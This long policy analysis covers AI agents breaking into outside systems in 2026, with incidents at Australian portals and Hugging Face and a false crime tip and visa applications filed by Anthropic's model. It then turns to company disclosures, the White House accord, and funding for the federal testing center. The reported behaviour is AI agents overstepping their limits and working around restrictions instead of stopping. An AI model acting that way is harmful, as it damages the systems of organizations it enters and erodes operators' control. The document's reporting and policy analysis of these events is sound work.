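The table can include only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is far more than the few cases that have made headlines. Undiscovered incidents have no discovery date, so any average leaves out the longest delays.

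This also makes the developers hard to compare. Suppose agents from the fictional Tern Labs enter ten outside systems in January. Tern finds four of the intrusions in March and never finds the rest, so its record shows four incidents, each with a two-month delay. If a rival's agents do the same thing, but the rival keeps searching until it finds the tenth intrusion in August, its record will show more incidents and slower detection. For the same reason, xAI's absence from the table does not show that its agents have never entered anyone's systems.

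### What the companies said, and what they changed

On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologized. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organizations. Another reason he gave was that staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts instead of government ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

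The first reason is understandable, since early accounts of a breach are often wrong and a false alarm makes a company look careless. But an early warning would have let the agency that runs the portal check its own records while OpenAI was still investigating. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

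OpenAI now says it will notify affected organizations immediately, even before it fully understands what happened, and then give them regular updates. It also monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, though one case is not much evidence.

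The company is also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the company is using AI models and around 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few smaller developers could afford a search on that scale, which is a good reason to catch incidents as they happen.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days by then, and it told the police the day after the hearing. Orr did not mislead the committee, because he was answering a question about Australia, but his answer did not cover incidents elsewhere.

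In its October 9 report, Anthropic blamed most of the incidents on "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explains the models' behavior, but not why the company took so long to notice it. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It had briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies and notified each agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The company also ended the automated test that had produced the Philadelphia tip and added a check to future tests. It plans to report further cases as they come to light, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

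### Inquiries in Washington, Canberra and Brussels

Congress began with a letter to Altman on August 3. In it, Representatives Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack. They wanted to know how the models had got around OpenAI's safeguards and why the company had not identified the activity sooner, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

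The incoming Democratic majorities have signaled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to assess the causes of serious incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

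Australia has gone further. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review of the OpenAI breaches, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report. The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI security incidents within a fixed time, and consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Albanese also said that Australia would set up an AI safety regulator. The government has agreed only to consider the reporting duty. OpenAI has said it would welcome one. Kwon said a mandatory framework would set "clear expectations", whereas OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions.

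The European Union already has a reporting law, but the Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in it. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta explain that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The law covers "serious incidents", such as those that cause death, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property, and the attack arguably did none of these. Guidance from the European Commission does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. American state laws on frontier AI have a similar gap, since no escape so far has clearly met their definition of a reportable incident.

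### Does the White House now require reports?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the confidential testing framework officials finished in August has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release.

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave Axios a statement that sounded like a mandate: AI companies had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and act quickly to repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays Axios' report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The leaders also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with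 a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The demand covered every AI company, not just frontier developers. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and neither Aydogan nor TVN24 mentions a statute, regulation or presidential order behind it. A company could also read "immediately" as immediately after the incident, after discovering it, or after confirming the facts, and OpenAI's explanation in Sydney shows how long a company could wait under the last reading.

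Officials' actions over the next week suggest that companies did not yet have a legal duty to report. At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to "develop protocols and mechanisms" for companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, in charge of designing the process. Two days after the meeting, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

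Clayton may have meant that companies should start reporting now and that formal rules would follow. He told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already had an inquiry into large AI developers, or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But their power to punish wrongdoing does not require companies to report it. The main federal hacking law also requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions. That law may therefore not support Clayton's position that "if your product does that, you are responsible."

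The White House therefore demands incident reports, but it has not identified any legal duty to provide them. On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed the September accord and set dates for internal controls and outside audits. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no duty to report incidents among the terms. The June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that a developer would still take a risk by ignoring the demand.

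### What counts as an incident

The most detailed federal text on reporting is voluntary. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Under the practices, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The practices also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

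The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident under the ten practices, although no one's system was hacked. A jailbreak would not qualify if the agent was following an attacker's instructions. Michael's process is supposed to cover jailbreaks too, so a company might still have to report such a jailbreak to the task force.

The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. Suppose Tern's monitoring system stops its agents from leaving a test environment 20 times in a month, always at the same weak point. Tern has had no incident, but other developers using similar software would benefit from knowing about the weakness. The practices set up channels for sharing such information with the three agencies (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

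A company has good reason to hesitate before using those channels. A useful report describes what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would value the same details. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible or to wait until the facts are certain, as OpenAI did with Australia. Reducing penalties for companies that report early and in full might help, but the organizations whose systems the agents entered would presumably still want the right to sue.

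## The September 2026 White House accord: a promise to self-police

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI had made no pledge to the White House in 2023.

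Other executives attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has an access agreement with the federal testing center but is not part of the accord. Meta and Nvidia are part of it but are not among the five developers known to have such an agreement.

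### Why the document has two names

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". News reports often use only half of it, so one document can look like two. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, for example, uses the first half for what Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network, and the second half as the agreement's title.

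The second half of the title describes the accord's contents, duties for companies that build frontier models. The first half uses the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that same day in place of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him explaining at the event that "the word super is the best word of all". His order also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so the companies signed before the government had defined the term. This probably matters little, because the promises are about frontier models.

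### The four points

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text that follows. Each company promises to:

1. implement "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
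2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee all this, receive the reviewers' reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The accord ends by acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies commit to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

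### How specific each point is, and who could check it

The promise about hacking is the most precise part of the accord because it concerns a result. If a company's model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, the company has broken its promise, however good its controls were. The promise also covers training, whereas the companies' 2023 promise to attack their own models applied only to major public releases. Outsiders can sometimes detect such hacking, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the attack on its systems.

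The meaning of access "in unintended ways" is still open to argument. Anthropic's model submitted its visa applications through a form that anyone can use, so the company could say that the model had not misused the website, and the State Department could reasonably disagree. The rest of the first point is looser, because the accord has no measure of "robust" and a company can monitor a dangerous ability without doing anything about it. Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, the four points include no promise to stop if a risk becomes too high.

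The second point depends on what "empower" means. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company had ignored them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A team with the authority to stop an unsafe test might have prevented the attack. A team that could only write memos probably would not have, but it would also satisfy the accord. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind a company has unless an employee speaks up.

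A company that never hires an auditor breaks the third point. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose Tern's main control is an engineer who reads 1 percent of its agents' logs every Friday. If the engineer does this reliably, an auditor could report that the control works as intended, even though reading so few logs would miss most break-ins. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

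The fourth point is the easiest to check if companies say which directors sit on the committee. Because a company only has to "designate" a committee, it could presumably use one it already has. Independence is harder to judge, because a founder who controls most of a company's votes can replace directors who cause trouble, even those with no other ties to the company.

### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who sees the audit

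Each company chooses its own auditor. Kumari notes that the accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. It also does not seem to specify who pays, but the companies have since agreed to "hire" auditors, so each will presumably pay its own, which would create a conflict of interest. They will also pay for their internal teams and controls. None of this money goes to the government's own testers.

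The audit goes to the board committee. Companies do not have to publish it, and the four points do not mention giving it to the government. Yet according to the accord, the steps will "give each company, its customers, and the public confidence" that the technology works as intended. An audit can reassure a company's directors, but it is harder to see how it would reassure customers who cannot read it.

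Suppose Tern's auditor discovers that the company's monitoring system stops recording whenever an agent opens a second browser. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks the engineers to fix it. They are busy with a launch and take five months. Tern has arguably kept all four promises, because it found the problem, reported it to the right people and fixed it, and the accord sets no time limit for repairs. Nobody outside Tern knows that for five months its agents could have entered other companies' systems without leaving a record.

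The accord also sets no date for hiring an auditor or forming a committee, and no penalty for a company that breaks any of its four points. According to The National Law Review, the accord does not put a federal agency in charge of supervising compliance or create a process for certifying it.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison to a constitution is weak, because American courts enforce the Constitution and no court can enforce the accord.

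Any sincere promise normally creates a moral obligation to keep it. The person who received it can complain if the other breaks it, and deserves a better explanation than that keeping it became inconvenient. The 2023 pledges were morally binding in the same sense, although the Biden White House called them "voluntary commitments". Trump's phrase therefore doesn't add a new kind of duty.

His emphasis may still have some effect. A company that had only announced a plan to hire an auditor could drop the plan when money was short, and critics could call the decision unwise but not dishonest. If the same company had publicly promised the president it would hire one, alongside its main competitors, it would have to explain why it had broken its word. Its employees might be the hardest to satisfy, since some joined because they care about safety and could leave.

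However, no court can rule on whether a company has met a moral obligation. If Anthropic and the State Department disagreed about whether a model had used a website in an unintended way, under the accord a committee of Anthropic's own board would be the first to decide. A moral obligation also gives the people harmed no right to compensation, and nobody can force the company to act. A contract would still bind the company under a new chief executive, but it is unclear how strongly that person would feel bound by a predecessor's signature on the accord.

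Moral reasons can also count against keeping a promise. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, it argued in part that acting alone might not make the public safer. A company could make a similar argument for ignoring an auditor's advice if it believed that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. It might be right, but it would be deciding a question in which it had a stake.

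Trump did mention punishment at the event. He said that when frontier models are not used for good, "I believe we are going to nab them", and Duball reports that he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. This was a warning to people who misuse AI, and it does not obviously apply to a developer that signs the accord and then skips its audit.

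### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Five days later he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs, citing a reported charter: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

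The task force's 120 days end around the beginning of February 2027. Its report will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

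At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks leads, to study risks. It also set up committees on incident reporting and response, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton telling CNBC that the group had "set out a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. He did not describe the protocol in that remark, and no published version seems to exist, so it is unclear whether the protocol includes any way to monitor the companies.

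Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". He told an interviewer in October, MeriTalk reports, that officials had to ensure the companies acted on their commitments, through a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that did not hold back development. He has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for governing AI. The Federal Reserve's examiners can demand a bank's records and order it to change its practices, but the accord gives Clayton neither power over an AI company.

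In November the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton's. The new task force targets foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, including corporate ones, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A developer that failed to form a board committee would not seem to belong to any of these groups.

Two House Democrats doubt that the White House effort will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. Trahan's point about durability is hard to answer, because the president created the task force on his own and he or a successor can close it the same way.

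### What the companies had done by December 2026

On December 3, a little more than nine weeks after the signing, members of the task force met representatives of the companies and agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the terms, which come from a White House statement:

- **By December 31, 2026:** the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls.
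- **By January 31, 2027:** the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have a committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord.

These dates make the accord much easier to check. If Tern has no auditor on New Year's Day, it will have missed a deadline it agreed to. The companies firmly committed to hiring auditors, but they will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. For the first point, they have until the end of the year to announce how they will implement controls, and another month to adopt minimum standards. In September they said that implementing these controls was "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

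The dates are also awkwardly ordered. Companies could hire their auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will use. A board committee that meets on the last day of January could have no audit to read. The task force's report to Trump is due at about the same time, so Clayton may have to recommend whether to write the accord into law before anyone knows how well it works.

News coverage up to early December does not identify any auditor that the six companies had hired for the accord, or any board committee they had formed or designated for it. The companies may have made arrangements that were not reported, and their deadlines had not yet passed. There is also no public sign of a government plan to monitor them. The reported terms do not require a company to prove to the White House that it has met a deadline, or specify who would announce a missed one.

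### The case for the accord

Supporters can point out that the White House and six companies reached an agreement while Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the event, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A statute could become outdated just as quickly, and a voluntary accord is easier to revise. But the companies have been slower to act on the accord than they were to sign it, and its first deadline comes three months after the ceremony.

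The National Law Review makes a stronger argument for flexibility. Developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. An independent auditor can adjust the tests as the models change, and management is no longer the only judge of its own controls. Banks, manufacturers and health care companies already rely on outside audits for this reason. This is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't justify leaving them voluntary. Congress could require annual audits and still let the auditors choose their methods, much as American law requires publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited.

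Reputation could also push companies to comply. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology, and told reporters that "this is a start". Once one company names a respected auditor, customers and reporters will ask the other five about theirs. This pressure should work fairly well for visible steps such as hiring an auditor, but it will work less well for the auditor's findings, because a company can keep a bad report private.

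Self-interest easily explains some of the welcome. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes founders and investors at an industry event in San Francisco who were delighted that the White House did not want to regulate them. A more measured article by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Londoño had also liked the voluntary approach of the June executive order, so his reservations do not come from a wish for heavier regulation.

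### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that voluntary promises cannot reduce the risks, and that the only way to do so is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. The accord does not change that race, so a company that delays a model because of a bad audit still loses time to its rivals, including companies such as Microsoft that did not sign.

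Defenders of the accord could point to the legal risks that developers face, though these risks existed before the accord. OpenAI is fighting a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A plaintiff might also cite the accord as evidence of what a careful company should do. But Anthropic also told investors that it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

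Critics also object that nobody monitors the companies. At the event, Trump explained, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." It is hard, and few people outside the industry have the skills, but the accord's third point assumes that an outside auditor can do it. If a private firm can examine a company's controls, a government office with enough money and staff could too, or could at least check the firm's work.

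The accord also leaves the role of the federal testing center unclear, because none of the four points mentions it. A company could argue that the center is an external evaluator, so a government test fulfills the third point. The December terms make this less plausible, since a company cannot hire the center. The examinations also differ, because the center mostly tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while the accord's auditors will check whether a company is watching its models properly, including during training.

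Developers might treat private audits as a substitute for government testing and give government testers less access. But nothing in the accord's four points cancels the existing agreements, and private audits and government testing could work well together. An auditor who found that Tern's monitoring had failed for five months could tell the center's testers where to look, if Tern allowed it. The companies could make such sharing a normal practice in the joint standards they have promised to write.

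## Public money: what the federal testing center has been given

The companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors but promised no money to the federal testing center. The center depends on Congress, which gave it $10 million a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026, FedScoop reports. (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026.) The White House and senior members of both parties say the center could use more money, but Congress has not yet provided it.

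### Ten million dollars a year

The center's money is a small part of NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion and set aside $55 million of that for its work on AI, which includes the center. Under the statement lawmakers published with the spending deal, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but only "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center. NIST could therefore have given the center less and still followed Congress's instructions. The deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Members of the House asked for an increase for fiscal 2027 in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

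The center's one other known source of federal money is the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. Transformer reports a $10 million loan from the fund. The center receives the loan over two years, so it had about $15 million in 2026, 50% more than its appropriation. The extra money will run out, and if the center has to repay the loan from its own budget, it will have less to spend later.

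Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) was more than $47 billion. At that rate, about $5.4 million an hour, the company takes in the center's annual appropriation in roughly two hours. This comparison doesn't show how much money the center needs, which depends on how many models it has to test, how thoroughly and how quickly.

### The request for fiscal 2027

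In spring 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million. This is the only program increase in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, mostly because one-time projects chosen by members of Congress would end. Quantum research would also lose about a third of its funding.

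In June, two NIST officials gave slightly different figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026): an increase of $17 million and a total of $28 million. The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment, which the budget submission counts as part of the existing base.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The center would get 34 new posts, including two for senior specialists in cyber offense. Pay and benefits for all 34 would cost about $5 million in the first year, and much of the rest of the increase would go to research contracts, equipment and outside services.

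NIST expects the center to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if Congress funds the increase, and four if it doesn't. By 2029, it expects 12 with the increase and five without it. These targets measure only part of the center's work, because it doesn't publish every evaluation. If the halt in publication since June continues, the center will miss its target even with the full increase.

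Neither chamber had settled the center's budget by mid-November. The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, down from $843.9 million in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal, who list no separate House figure for the center. The House total is about $4 million less than the administration requested, so the House could still fund the increase for the center, but only with cuts to other research much like those the administration proposed.

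The Senate moved more slowly, and its Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The bill would provide a total of $81.1 billion for agencies including the FBI and NASA, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That total doesn't indicate how much a small office like the center would get.

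When Congress is late with a spending bill, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most agencies at about the previous year's funding level. The center would then get roughly $10 million a year until Congress agreed on a different amount, whatever the president had requested.

### The British institute

Journalists often compare the center with Britain's AI Security Institute, but their figures seem to conflict. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that the British institute's budget is about eight times the center's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has "almost six times" the center's funding.

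The two figures start from different American totals. AP counts only the $10 million appropriation, and eight times that is $80 million. Transformer includes the loan, for a total of $15 million, and six times that is $90 million. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The administration's request would bring the center to about a third of that amount.

The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center and almost six times the money, so it can spend more per employee, perhaps on higher pay, computing power or outside research. The comparison is rough because the American government pays for some testing through other agencies. The center's $10 million does not cover the NSA's classified test of cyber abilities, for example.

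Some of the British institute's advantages have little to do with money. Like the American center, it cannot regulate developers directly. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer concludes that the institute has more influence across its government than the center has in Washington. If Congress gave the center $90 million, it could run many more tests, but senior officials could still ignore the results.

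### The $20 million bill and the $100 million amendment

H.R. 9363, the House bill that would put the center into law, authorizes $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" when the House Science Committee met to amend the bill in June. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it. He argued that the center would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount, but admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much it needed.

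The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, though not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment. In July, Obernolte told a hearing that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told him that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

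The bill stayed at $20 million despite this support because of a House rule. According to Transformer, the rule prevents a bill from allocating more money to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million for the center. The rule helps appropriators control spending, but the ceiling isn't an estimate of what the center needs.

Reports differ on what happened to the amendment. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the rule stopped amendments on funding before members formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered his and withdrew it. The accounts may be compatible, since members sometimes offer an amendment to argue for it in public and then withdraw it because they know it cannot pass. Babin's worry about the bill's progress would fit that explanation.

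The $100 million figure is also hard to evaluate because it appears in proposals that would give the center different jobs. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan included the same sum in their draft Great American AI Act, which would also have the center license and oversee the organizations that audit developers, something it does not do now. A center that only tests models might need less. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that with $20 million, the center could do roughly what it does now, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

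These sums are easy to confuse because the center can spend only some of them:

| Sum | Origin | Can the center spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | Appropriations for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| About $5 million a year | Technology Modernization Fund loan, over two years | Yes, but it is a loan |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Only if Congress appropriates it |
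| $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | No |

If H.R. 9363 became law, appropriators could still give the center $10 million, or nothing. A low authorization could also make an increase harder, because House rules let members object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, and the administration's request for 2027 is $7 million more than the bill would authorize. The House often waives such objections, but the center's supporters would have to secure a waiver as well as the funding.

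The November election has made the bill's future less certain. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and H.R. 9363 will expire with it unless both chambers pass the bill in time for the president to sign it. Other AI bills are competing for the same few weeks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, for example, that Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass a bill letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems.

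House Republicans also hope to pass an AI bill that dates from the summer and would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Neither the sum nor the dates match H.R. 9363, so the article probably refers to one of Obernolte's broader proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

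If H.R. 9363 expires, a member can reintroduce it in January. The committee approved it unanimously, and Lofgren wanted more money, so the new majority has little obvious reason to oppose it. But the president can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

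### Pay and hiring

With more money, the center could hire more people, but it would still have trouble finding them. Kratsios told the July hearing that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to work in government for a limited time, on "tours of duty".

Most of the new technical posts in NIST's request would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. People might accept less than a developer would pay because they find the work interesting or want to serve the public, and some already have. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

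Short tours of duty would bring in recent experience, but they could cause a conflict of interest. An engineer who hopes to work for Tern Labs in two years may be reluctant to write a damning report about its new model. Rules on which models a person may test, or a waiting period before they join a company they have examined, would reduce this problem but make the job less attractive to some applicants.

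H.R. 9363 would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it too, because he wasn't sure what the right number was. The limit could therefore keep the center from hiring all the specialists it wanted, even if it got more money.

Hiring is also slow. NIST estimates that its 34 new posts would provide the work of 25 full-time employees in the first year, because it could not fill them all at once. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed about $38 million of the $51 million Congress appropriated for its AI work. It planned to commit $70 million the next year, more than that year's appropriation, so the delay did not necessarily waste money. These figures cover the whole AI program, and the center may have used its full share. But they suggest that a funding increase would take a year or more to produce many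 more tests.

### Two directors in one year

The White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. AP reports that other staff have also left. The acting director can keep the tests running, but he also runs an agency with more than 2,700 positions, so he has less time than a full-time director would to negotiate with developers or persuade Congress to increase the budget.

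Burns's removal may also make recruiting harder. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer. Before they give up a well-paid job to join the center, they now have to consider whether the White House might hold their former employer against them. The administration could reasonably reply that a director should not come from a company the center tests, but that concern would apply to every developer, and the government could address it by keeping the director out of decisions about that company.

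### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, AP described a looser arrangement of informal reporting.

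The fiscal 2026 spending deal barred agencies from shifting funds to relocate employees without approval from Congress. If similar terms still apply, a formal transfer might need that approval, but an informal reporting line probably would not.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI. The June export controls on Anthropic's models give this argument some support, since the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose them. If the center's staff had worked beside the people making that decision, they could at least have explained the results.

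Critics fear that the White House could change the center's findings or keep them quiet to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and that this draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

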